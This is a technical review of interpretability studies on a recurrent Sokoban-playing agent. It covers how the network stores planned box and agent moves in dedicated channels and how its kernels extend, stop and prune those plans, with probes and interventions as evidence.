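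In a test of data efficiency, the agents trained on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) then did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. In another test, agents trained on levels with four boxes had to solve levels with seven. Performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). An earlier agent that planned with an explicit learned model had lost 34% in the same test.

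Extra thinking time raised the agent's success on medium levels by about 5%. The agent was forced to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running on the unchanged board. An LSTM without convolutions showed no such gain.

The last of the three tests is the most informative about what happens inside the network. A fixed mapping from boards to moves would not improve when given the same board again, so the DRC must be running a computation that takes more than one game step. But the test doesn't identify the computation, since a maze network that fills in dead ends also improves with more iterations.

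### What the extra time does

In the replication, six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7%, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same 4.7% to showing the network the first observation ten times, so the two papers disagree on how many thinking steps produced the gain.

The extra time mostly prevents hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one example, it pushed two boxes in the wrong order and cut a third off from its target, but with time to think, it got the order right. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. However, the number of thinking steps needed was only weakly related to the number of positions that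 A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so what makes a level hard for the network is probably different from what makes it hard for A*.

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the benefit of eight thinking steps throughout training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed constant on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network became better at judging when to think on medium levels, so the extra thinking steps helped less. If so, the decline does not mean that the network planned less.

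The agent seems to give itself extra thinking time. It sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which the researchers call pacing. They found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five steps. A six-step cycle incurs 0.6 in step penalties, and the delay reduces the discounted value of all later rewards by about 17%. Since pacing survives two billion steps of training despite these losses, it probably brings some benefit.

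Three experiments support the idea that the benefit is time to compute:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Thirty steps is the median solution length for unfiltered levels.
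- They trained new agents that could choose to stand still, at a lower penalty than for moving. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more the agents did so, while the total time spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant.

The first two experiments show that the walking is mostly unnecessary, because the agent behaves much the same if the network runs for longer instead. The cycles that remained may be accidental. The paper calls pacing "purposeful", which is best read as a claim about why training preserved the behaviour. A classifier trained to detect from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, with an accuracy score of 31% compared with 13% for always answering yes. The network may therefore pace without representing that it is doing so.

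### Decoding future moves from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for 250 million steps. Their agent saw the 8 × 8 playing area as a stack of symbolic maps instead of an image. They reasoned that an agent might plan by storing, at each square, what will happen there in the future, and they tested for two such facts:

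- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
- whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Suppose four squares P, Q, R and S lie in a row, with the agent on P, a box on Q and a target on S. The agent pushes the box two squares to the right and never comes back. The box label is "right" at Q and R, because the box leaves both in that direction, and "never" at P and S. Q and R also have a directional agent label, because the agent steps onto both while pushing. After the first push, both labels at Q change to "never". These labels describe what the agent does later, so nobody can assign them until the level is over.

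A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum for each possible label and choose the label with the largest sum. The smallest probes received only the 32 cell-state numbers at one square in one layer, and had 160 weights. The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and counts all five labels equally. Otherwise, a probe could score well by predicting "never" for every square, since the agent and boxes never use many of the squares.

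For both facts and in all three layers, the probes did far better than baseline probes that received the raw observation of the same square. Widening the input to a three-by-three patch barely improved the probes on the cell state, although it helped the baseline considerably. The network therefore stores information about a square's future at that square. However, the baseline is weak, because the raw observation of a single square shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. Beating this baseline shows that the network has computed something from the rest of the board, but a crude guess about likely routes might beat it too.

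Scores on difficult levels are stronger evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels, using all three layers together. For the agent probe, they labeled squares by the direction in which the agent leaves, not the direction from which it arrives. The probe data excluded the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score was 86.4% for box moves and 72.3% for agent moves. Even 50 steps before a box move, the box probe predicted it at least 90% of the time. Since a level lasts at most 120 steps, the network often holds much of its solution long before carrying it out.

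### How decoded plans grow

The decoded box labels, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes take time to develop. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 levels and found that the labels decoded at each tick matched its later behaviour increasingly well. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the routes starting at boxes also grew longer with thinking time. Some of the early improvement could come from the probes, which Bush and colleagues had trained only on states from the end of a game step. The increase in length is harder to explain this way because it continues over several whole steps.

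In the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the two parts may meet in the middle. Several routes can grow in the same tick. The agent also revises plans that contain a mistake. In one level, the decoded route first took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and its target. A longer route replaced this one within a few ticks. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one of them switched to a free target. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent's method resembles a parallel search in both directions.

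The levels in these examples were handmade and chosen to make the patterns easy to see, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs in ordinary play. Tests on altered levels make it less likely that the arrows are a by-product of choosing the next move. When the agent was removed from the board, so that no move could have any effect, the network still formed routes between boxes and targets. In some of these levels the routes later vanished, which the researchers could not explain. When a new wall appeared across a planned route, the network formed a different one.

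The probes also help to explain pacing. At the start of a cycle on hard levels, the box probe's F1 score averaged 51%, compared with 68% at matching times in levels where the agent wasn't pacing, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise, but this is weaker evidence because a poor plan has more room to improve.

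### Changing the plan

A network may contain information that it never uses, so a successful probe does not show that the decoded plan guides the agent. Bush and colleagues tested this by writing new labels into the cell state. For each label k, a trained probe has a vector of weights w, and adding that vector to the cell state g at a square makes the network represent the label more strongly there:

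$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. In one set of levels the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at one square to start the agent or box on the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

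| Layer changed | Walking: trained probe | Walking: random vectors | Pushing: trained probe | Pushing: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often succeeded too, perhaps because disturbing the short route in almost any way leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. The trained vectors differed most clearly from the random ones for pushing in the third layer, where they succeeded about twenty times as often.

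The researchers specified only the first move of the long route, and the network produced the rest. In their illustrated examples, the plan decoded after the intervention followed the long route. This suggests that the network uses the inserted label as part of a plan and builds on it, rather than only changing its move on that one square.

Ordinary levels are a harder test. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in about 24,000 positions from hard levels. Adding a fixed vector was not enough, so they raised the desired label's score to a chosen strength and set the other labels' scores to zero. Changing the box label altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent label worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser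 criterion.

The low figure for agent labels is compatible with the near-perfect walking results in the handmade levels. In the walking levels, the agent had to choose a path before it reached any boxes, whereas on hard levels its movements mostly serve pushes already in the box plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from their own handmade levels that box moves take priority and agent moves are a secondary guide. They also found that when they stopped intervening, the network usually dropped the inferior plan and formed a better one.

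Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans could be decoded more accurately also gained more from five extra thinking steps. Both could simply increase with training, so this correlation is weaker evidence about the role of the plans than the interventions are.

### Beyond the training board

The DRC's readout accepts only a 10 × 10 board, but its recurrent layers work on any size. Without retraining the recurrent layers, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the readout with probes that predict the next action at every square, and combined these predictions into a single move. The agent then solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted the original board.

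The agent still struggled with long routes. In a test level where boxes had to travel through a zigzag of corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on larger ones, however long it could think. Time is therefore not the only constraint on the DRC's plans, since even a slow wave would eventually reach the end of the corridor. The best maze networks generalize much further beyond their training size, to boards hundreds of squares across.

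### What a readable plan leaves open

The decoded map of arrows is a plan in a limited sense. It gives the direction in which a box will next leave each square, but not when, or which box the agent will push first. The order often decides whether a level can be solved. Taufeeque and colleagues could decode which box the agent would push next with an F1 score of 74.2%, but changing that information affected the agent's action as intended in only 5.5% of cases.

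The two groups also disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues count evaluation as part of planning, and they see evidence of it when the network abandons a route that would not work. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several candidate plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They saw plans change, but found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once or compared their values. A probe on the whole board recovered the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares that the agent still had to visit. Probes on single squares recovered it less well, and the researchers saw no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans. They conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in this sense. Their caution is reasonable, since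 a linear probe can miss a comparison that the network represents in some other way.

The disagreement bears on whether the agent is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. A network could hold a plan, revise it and act on it without scoring any options, for example if a blocked route faded from the plan and another grew in its place.

The probes also don't show how an arrow gets to its square. In the row P, Q, R, S, value could spread from the target at S to R and then to Q, with each square pointing towards its best neighbour. Or the network could store no values and copy the arrow "right" from R to Q. In both cases, a probe would find an arrow at R and then at Q. Routes that grow forwards from a box fit less well with value spreading from the target alone, but they still don't identify the rule that extends them. Taufeeque and colleagues even decoded similar plans, with an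 F1 score of 84.5%, from a network with no recurrence. To find the rule, researchers had to identify the channels that hold the arrows and examine the weights that connect them.

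## How the Sokoban agent stores planned moves square by square

The arrows that the probes decoded also appear in individual channels, so reading them doesn't require training a classifier. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the outputs of the DRC's three layers and found that many of them each stand for one direction of movement. Another version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, defines a path channel by what its activation predicts. In some path channels, a high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in the channel's direction. Others represent the agent's own moves in the same way.

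### A box that goes down and then right

In this small level the agent starts on O, the box is on P and the target is T.

```
# O # #
# P # #
K Q # #
L R S T
```

The agent has to push the box down twice and then right twice. After the two downward pushes the agent is on Q and the box is on R. To push the box right, the agent must stand on L, so it walks left to K and down to L first. The whole solution takes six moves, four of which are pushes. At the start of the level, a complete plan would look like this in the path channels:

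| Channel | Active squares |
|---|---|
| Box-down | P, Q |
| Box-right | R, S |
| Agent-down | O, P, K |
| Agent-left | Q |
| Agent-right | L, R |

No box channel is active at T, because the box stays there. Following the directions from P, square by square, gives the box's route. A longer route would use more squares but no more channels, which suits a network that has a fixed number of channels and applies the same weights at every square.

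Some real channels signal a planned move with strongly negative numbers, so "active" means far from zero in whichever direction the channel uses. L1H17 (channel 17 in the output of the middle layer, counting layers from 0) goes negative where a box will move down, while L1H13 rises to about 0.75 where a box will move right. Most channels' activations are also shifted about a square from the squares they describe, usually up, left or both. L0H17, another box-right channel, is shifted one square up, so for the box's moves from R and S it would be active at Q and the wall above S. The shifts probably arise because the network's first convolutions use four-by-four kernels, which have no central square. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's shift by trying offsets of up to two squares in each direction, and corrected for it in their pictures.

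### What the 96 channels hold

| Group | Channels | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Agent-movement | 10 | Future agent moves in one direction (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
| Combined path | 29 | Mixtures of two or more directions |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| Grid-next-action | 4 | The agent's next move, at its own square |
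| Pooled-next-action | 4 | The agent's next move, repeated at every square |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The combined channels mix directions. For example, L1H4 is positive where a box will move left and negative where it will move right, while L1H20 marks every square that a box will soon leave, whichever way it goes. Among the entity channels, L2H7 marks boxes and targets that the agent has not yet dealt with.

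Nine of the box-movement channels are in the first layer, seven in the middle layer and four in the last. All eight next-action channels are in the last layer, the only layer the readout uses.

Four channels would be enough to store one direction per square, but the network uses many more for this information. This is partly because each layer keeps its own version of the plan, and partly because the network stores imminent moves separately from distant ones.

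### Two planned moves at one square

Suppose one box will cross square X from left to right, and another will later move down through X. If box-right and box-down were simply both active at X, nothing would show which move comes first. The network would probably also lose one of the moves, because the channels that hold imminent moves inhibit each other when they represent different moves at the same square.

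The DRC gets around this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. The long-term channels are not part of the mutual inhibition. In the example, a short-term channel would hold "right" at X while a long-term channel held "down".

To see what happens after the first move, Taufeeque and colleagues collected squares where a move in another direction was followed later by a move down. They lined up the recordings so that the first move fell at time 0, and averaged three short-term and three long-term box-down channels. The long-term channels were active well before time 0. The short-term channels became active only afterwards, once "down" was the next move at that square. The later move passes from the long-term to the short-term channels mainly through the gate that scales new input to a layer's memory.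 It stays out of the short-term channel while that gate is near 0 and enters when the gate is near 1.

Channels differ in some ways that the average doesn't show, and the handover is sometimes closer to copying a move than to transferring it. According to the informal notes that accompany the channel list, L0H14 fades as other channels take over its box-down moves, but L0H24, which holds distant upward pushes, stays active after the short-term channels have begun to hold them too.

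The list marks eight of the 30 channels that hold a single direction as long-term. Seven are for box moves, with at least one for each direction, and only one is for agent moves. This makes sense if the agent's route mostly follows from the box plan, since the network can then compute the agent's steps when they are needed.

It is less clear what would happen at a square that needs three different moves. The long-term channels could store both later moves, but their activations would not obviously show the order. Such squares are probably rare in levels with four boxes.

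### From a box plan to the next move

The agent can only carry out its own moves, so the network has to convert the box plan into agent moves. For a push this is simple, because the agent always stands directly behind the box and moves in the same direction. In the small level, box-down is active at P and Q. Shifting that pattern up one square gives O and P, where the agent will stand when it pushes. Likewise, shifting box-right one square left from R and S gives L and R.

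Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that copy the box-down channel L1H17 into the agent-down channel L1H18, shifted one square up. L1H17 is negative where it represents a planned push, and the connecting weights turn this into a negative new input and a negative output factor. Their product is positive, so L1H18 represents the same move with a positive number. Weights of opposite sign in the lower corners of the same kernels help the network pick one path when several run in parallel.

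Shifted pushes account for four of the agent's six moves. The other two, left from Q and down from K, only take the agent round to the far side of the box. The agent-movement channels compute these connecting routes with their own extension weights, which spread planned moves along a path much as the box channels do.

The network then has to pick out the one move to make now, using four grid-next-action channels, one per direction. According to the main description, these channels mark the next move at the agent's square, but according to the detailed channel list, they cover the next few moves. If the list is right, the immediate move must also be the strongest, or the network could act out of order. At least one channel, L2H21, helps prevent that. It is the agent's only long-term channel, and it suppresses the grid-next-action channel for "right" at squares where the move to the right is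 still far off.

Finally, the pooling connection takes the maximum of each grid-next-action channel over the board and sends it to every square of the matching pooled-next-action channel. The readout can then find the chosen direction at any square without locating the agent. Pooling discards position, which the network needs to store a plan but not to read out the chosen direction.

### Clearing the memory of the path channels

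If the path channels hold a plan that the network builds up over several game steps, erasing their memory should make the network perform worse. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on whole parts of the network, replacing activations with their average values at the first tick of every step. Averaging the cell state, an LSTM's usual memory, cut the share of levels solved by 21.3%, while averaging the layers' outputs cut it by 100%. This suggests that the outputs carry most of the information from one step to the next, which is why the inventory covers outputs. But the averaged activations are unlike any that occur in play, which may account for some of that total failure.

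For the channel groups, they used a less disruptive method. They ran the network from a blank state on the previous observation for one game step (three ticks) and copied the resulting values into the chosen channels. These channels then held only what the network could compute from that one observation in that time. All other channels kept their normal contents. The test used medium-difficulty levels.

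| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |

If these are relative falls, as the description implies, clearing all the path channels reduced the share of levels the network solved from about 77% to about 32%. The random selection makes the number of channels equal, because 59 channels can hold more information than 37, regardless of what they represent. Even then, clearing path channels did about four times as much damage.

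The comparison is a somewhat weaker test than it looks, because 16 of the 37 other channels hold either the positions of things on the board or the next action. The network can mostly recompute these at each step, so losing their past contents should do little harm.

The 10.5% figure also doesn't mean that the network could do without the other 37 channels, because the result concerns only memory, and a channel can be essential without storing anything. For example, according to the notes on L1H10, an entity channel that responds to boxes, targets and the agent, removing it changed 18 out of 20 levels.

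### Changing planned moves by hand

Clearing memory shows that the path channels matter, but not that each one is labeled correctly. To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moments of play and edited the activations in ways that should change the agent's next action if the labels were correct. They counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action they aimed for. This matches the looser of the two criteria in their earlier probe study, which supplied the figures for comparison.

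| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box plan, through a probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent plan, through a probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels confirm their labels but are weak evidence of planning. These channels feed the readout almost directly, so changing them is close to changing the action itself. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative because those channels are several stages earlier and influence the agent only through the route described above.

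Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that editing by channel label works better than editing through probes. The difference is large for the agent's moves, but for the box's moves it is under four points and the margins of error overlap. The two studies also appear from their descriptions to have used different levels, with hard ones for the probes and medium ones for the channels. It is safer to conclude that simple labels steer the boxes at least as well as trained classifiers do, which is impressive for labels that people assigned by inspection.

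Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the 53.2% score for agent-movement channels to the fact that these channels affect the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, whereas their test also included pushes. If edits failed during every push and succeeded at all other times, a score of 53% would mean that pushes made up 47% of the moves. That is plausible, since they make up two thirds of the moves in the small level above. The explanation also fits the evidence from probes that box moves take priority over agent moves. It remains untested, but an easy test would be to repeat the edits only while the agent is walking freely and see whether the score rises towards 100%.

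### How far to trust the labels

Everything above depends on labels that people assigned by looking at pictures of activations and forming hypotheses. The notes mark some of these labels as tentative. The entry for L1H14, one of the three long-term channels in the handover measurement, reads "longer-term down moves?". L2H25 counts as a combined path channel, but its entry begins with "unclear" and suggests that one of its squares may track value or elapsed time. The recorded shifts also disagree in places. The notes put L1H13 one square to the left, while the table of computed offsets puts it one square up.

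An automatic labelling program gives a rough check on the hand labels. It labels a channel when the channel's activations predict a type of move with an AUC above 95%. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a square where the move will happen gets a stronger signal than one where it won't. On the hand-labelled network, the program found all four pooled-next-action channels and three of the four grid-next-action channels. Its labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

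The program seems to have counted more box channels than people did by hand. Its table gives 31 box channels and 7 agent channels for run bkynosqi, which *Trained learned planners*, the repository of released models, lists as the main DRC(3,3). The hand inventory has 20 and 10. (The row is tagged "Manual", but its counts match the program's reported results and not the inventory.) Some of the extra box channels may be ones that people had classed as combined, since a channel that mixes several directions can still predict one of them well.

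As another check, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much of each channel's activity the labels explain by fitting it with a weighted sum of 17 features. Five features described the current board, including the positions of the agent and the empty targets. The other twelve described future box moves, future agent moves and the next action, each in four directions.

| Group | Correlation, all 17 features | Correlation, current board only |
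|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent-movement and next-action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Unlabelled | 40.2% | 15.5% |

The gap between the two columns is good evidence that the box channels hold information about the future. (The accompanying text says that the current board alone gave correlations below 20% for every channel, but the averages in the table contradict this.) The left-hand column gives weaker support for the labels. A correlation of 66.4% accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a channel, and correlations for the box channels range from 36% to 86%. The fit could also use all 17 features, so a channel's own label may explain even less of the variation.

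Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds, because features that are either on or off can't capture a plan that strengthens gradually, an alternative that the network later rejects, or the difference between short-term and long-term storage. This defence is fair, and the AUC figures support it. The short-term box channels predict moves in the next ten steps with an AUC above 95%, and the long-term channels do about as well for later moves. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on the same work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues add that the long-term channels are much worse at predicting imminent moves, as they should be if short-term and long-term storage are separate.

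AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it can be high when the correlation is modest. It can also overstate accuracy when few squares are involved. If a box will move right from two of the 64 playable squares, an AUC of 95% means that about three of the other 62 squares have higher activations than a typical correct one. The channels are reliable guides to the plan, but they can mark several squares incorrectly at any given moment.

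The 21 unlabelled channels are the largest gap. They don't form a clearly separate class, since the features explain one of them, L1H3, better than they explain the average box channel. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the unlabelled channels as not very useful in the channel list, but write in the main text that they sometimes matter and seem to come into play on harder levels. They are confident that these channels influence the action only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out a second route to the action. To test for one, they would have to change the unlabelled channels while holding the short-term path channels fixed, and check whether the agent's move stayed the same.

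Such channels could explain why the agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet account for how or when it switches.

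## How the Sokoban agent extends, stops and prunes its plans

The path channels hold the agent's planned moves. In the weights that feed these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that start a plan, lengthen it, stop it and choose between alternatives. Kernels like these would produce the growth that Bush and colleagues had seen in a separately trained network, where decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

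The small level used earlier to introduce the path channels is enough to show most of the mechanism.

```
# O # #
# P # #
K Q # #
L R S T
```

The agent is on O, the box on P and the target on T. The finished box plan is "down" on P and Q and "right" on R and S. (Some channels use negative numbers for planned moves. Below, a positive activation means support for a move, whichever sign the channel uses.)

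### Starting next to boxes and targets

The encoder's two convolutions have no nonlinear function between them, and a chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore merge the encoder's two 4 × 4 kernels and the 3 × 3 kernel that follows them into one 9 × 9 kernel, which maps the coloured squares of the board directly to a channel's gates.

In the first layer's box-movement channels, the merged kernels activate squares in the channel's direction from a box or the agent, and in the opposite direction from a target. In a box-right channel, for example, a target activates squares to its left, since pushing a box right from there moves it towards the target. One box-right channel, L0H17, starts segments only at boxes and the agent.

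In the small level, the useful starts are "down" on P and "right" on S. The encoder probably also starts segments that lead nowhere, such as "up" on P, because the same kernels respond to every box, whatever its best route.

### Copying a move to the next square

Linear plan-extension kernels copy a planned move one square onward in the same channel. One kernel copies forwards, in the direction the box will move, and another copies backwards. Along a row of squares numbered from left to right, a simplified version of the update for a box-right channel is

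$$r'_k = w_0\,r_k + w_f\,r_{k-1} + w_b\,r_{k+1} + e_k$$

where r is the activation before the update and r′ the activation after it. The weight w₀ preserves what is already on square k, w_f copies from the left neighbour (forward extension) and w_b copies from the right neighbour (backward extension). The last term, e, collects the contributions of the encoder and of the channels that mark boxes and targets. The formula leaves out turns and the gates of the LSTM.

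In the small level, a single update completes the four-move plan by spreading "down" forwards from P to Q and "right" backwards from S to R.

Longer routes often need turns between the two starting points. A turn kernel passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, and the same kernel handles both orders of the two moves. Suppose "down" is active on Q. The turn kernel supports "right" on R, because a box that arrives from Q could go right next. It also supports "right" on K, because a box pushed right from K would land on Q. The support on K is useless here, since nothing brings a box to K.

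The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a plan tends to run straight until something blocks it, then turn. In slides on the same work, Taufeeque and colleagues say the network first extends plans in straight lines, then adds turns near walls or near squares that already hold a perpendicular move.

This simple picture comes from averages over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues also plot the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to one another, and report that many show the ideal pattern but most don't. The average is still informative because each channel sums its inputs from all the others, and the box-down channels hold similar maps. But no single kernel has to work as the simplified formula does.

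### Stopping at walls, boxes and targets

On their own, the extension kernels would never stop copying. In the small level, "right" would spread from S onto T, although a box on T should stay there, and "down" would spread backwards from P onto O, although no box comes from O. Negative contributions to the path channels cancel this unwanted spread at both ends. Other negative contributions keep plans from running into walls.

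Taufeeque and colleagues show this for L1H13, a box-right channel in the middle layer that receives a finished plan from L0H17 in the layer below. The extension kernels push activation past both ends of the plan, and the encoder and the first layer's target channels add negative values on those squares. The paper's descriptions of the rear end differ slightly. One puts the overflow on the box's own square, while another puts the encoder's negative contribution on the square to the left of the box. The second makes more sense, because box-right must stay active on the square the box will leave.

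The encoder's negative contributions also remove moves that the agent has already made. After the first push in the small level, the box is on Q and the agent on P. The next image of the board shows these positions, so the encoder cancels "down" on P, which is now behind the box. The plan thus shrinks from the box's end towards the target as the agent carries it out. The negative contributions also keep the kernels from extending the plan backwards again.

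### Erasing a failed segment

Because a convolution copies negative numbers in the same way as positive ones, the extension kernels can carry a wall's negative number back along a segment that runs into the wall. The backward kernel does this for segments that grew forwards from a box, and the forward kernel does it for segments that grew backwards from a target.

As an invented example of the formula above, suppose a segment in a box-right channel has grown leftwards from a target until it reached a wall. The wall square stays at −1, the three squares to its right start at 0.8, and each update sets each of the three to half its own value plus half its left neighbour's.

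| Update | Wall | Next to the wall | Second square | Third square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.55 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.78 | −0.1 | 0.58 |

A wavefront of negative numbers moves back towards the target, erasing the segment. Dead-end filling works in the same direction, also starting at the blocked end of a branch, but it closes cells permanently, whereas a later positive signal could restore an erased move.

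### A level with two equal routes

When several routes work, the network selects one through a winner-take-all mechanism in its short-term path channels. Planned moves in different directions at the same square inhibit each other, and the strongest suppresses the rest. On average, the weights subtract each direction's activation from all the others, and a sigmoid function, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, sharpens the result.

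As a made-up example of how a small lead grows, suppose "down" is at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48 on a box's square. At each update, a direction's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus 0.5 times the other's, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The values become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, 0.66 and 0.34, 0.82 and 0.18, and finally 1 and 0. Without the subtraction, both directions reach 1 after two updates.

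A perfect tie would last forever under this rule. In the network, the down channel supports itself more strongly than the right channel does, which is enough to break ties.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by moving down then right or right then down. They tracked the box-down channel L1H17 and the box-right channel L1H13. Steps and ticks are both numbered from 0, and each step has three ticks.

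| Time | What the two channels show |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Both routes are already visible because of the encoder. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square. |
| Step 0, tick 2 to step 1, tick 1 | Both routes grow, from the box and from the target. |
| Step 1, tick 2 | "Down" wins on the box's square. |
| Up to step 2, tick 1 | Extension continues, while the right-then-down route loses its activation. |

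The choice takes four ticks from the first picture, or a little over one game step. To check what causes it, the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes stayed active, as in the made-up example without subtraction.

If the ablation zeroed whole kernels, it also removed the turn weights between these channels. That probably doesn't matter here, because each route has one straight segment from the box and another into the target, and the two can meet at the corner without a turn kernel. The ablation is good evidence that these connections suppress the losing route, at least in this level. It doesn't show that the network generally picks the best route, since both were equally good here. In other tests, the network could settle on the longer of two routes.

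### A level that requires backtracking

Pruning and winner-take-all work together in a 20 × 20 level where the obvious route fails. The plan grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The outcome depends on three squares on the target's side, which Taufeeque and colleagues call D1, D2 and D3.

1. The chain from the target reaches D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. Since it is tracing the box's route in reverse, upwards means that the box would come down, and left means that it would come from the left, moving right. The two options therefore appear in the box-down and box-right channels.
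2. Box-down is much stronger, because linear kernels have larger weights than turn kernels. It wins at D1, and the chain continues up to D2.
3. A wall blocks the way at D2, so the chain turns and continues in a box-right channel, L2H9, until it hits another wall at D3.
4. The output gate of L2H9 is strongly negative on the wall at D3. The forward extension kernels carry this negative activation back towards D2, and the box-down activation at D1 weakens.
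5. Box-right can now take over at D1. The chain follows the new route and joins the one from the box.

The paper describes the turn at D2 as a turn to the right, which fits the way the box moves. The chain, however, has to move left to find squares from which a push right leads to D2. This also explains why the forward kernels do the erasing, since "forward" in a box-right channel means from left to right.

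In the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, the failed chain appears at step 5, tick 1, and the correct route at step 9, tick 1. The agent therefore took at most twelve ticks, or four game steps, to back out and find the new route.

To test whether the negative activation at the wall causes the change of route, Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations on the wall squares near D3 positive by replacing them with their absolute values. The network no longer backtracked. By the time it would normally have found the correct route, its plan ran through the wall.

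They then repeated the intervention on moments from 512 levels, selecting cases in which the activation of a planned move fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square had gone negative in the same path channel. Making that neighbour positive prevented the planned move from weakening in 85.1% ± 5.0 of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% ± 3.3 for short-term ones.

The researchers expected such a difference. Long-term channels hold moves that are still far off, and negative activation there mostly means that a route has failed. In short-term channels, negative activation also comes from winner-take-all inhibition and from heuristics that keep boxes from getting stuck, so a planned move may fade for reasons unrelated to a wall further along. The researchers believe that filtering out such cases would raise the lower figure, but they have not done so.

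Taking the absolute value makes both tests less precise because it replaces a negative signal with an equally strong positive one. The extension kernels would copy the positive value to the next square, which could keep a planned move active even if something else had caused it to weaken. Setting the square to zero would remove the negative signal without adding a positive one. The 85.1% figure covers only moves that faded next to a negative square, so it doesn't measure how often the network abandons plans in other ways.

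### How fast plans spread

The DRC's reach limits a plan's growth to three squares per tick, or nine per game step. A plan can approach that speed only because every layer has path channels and can extend the plan it receives from the previous layer. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as one reason the network has so many channels for the same direction.

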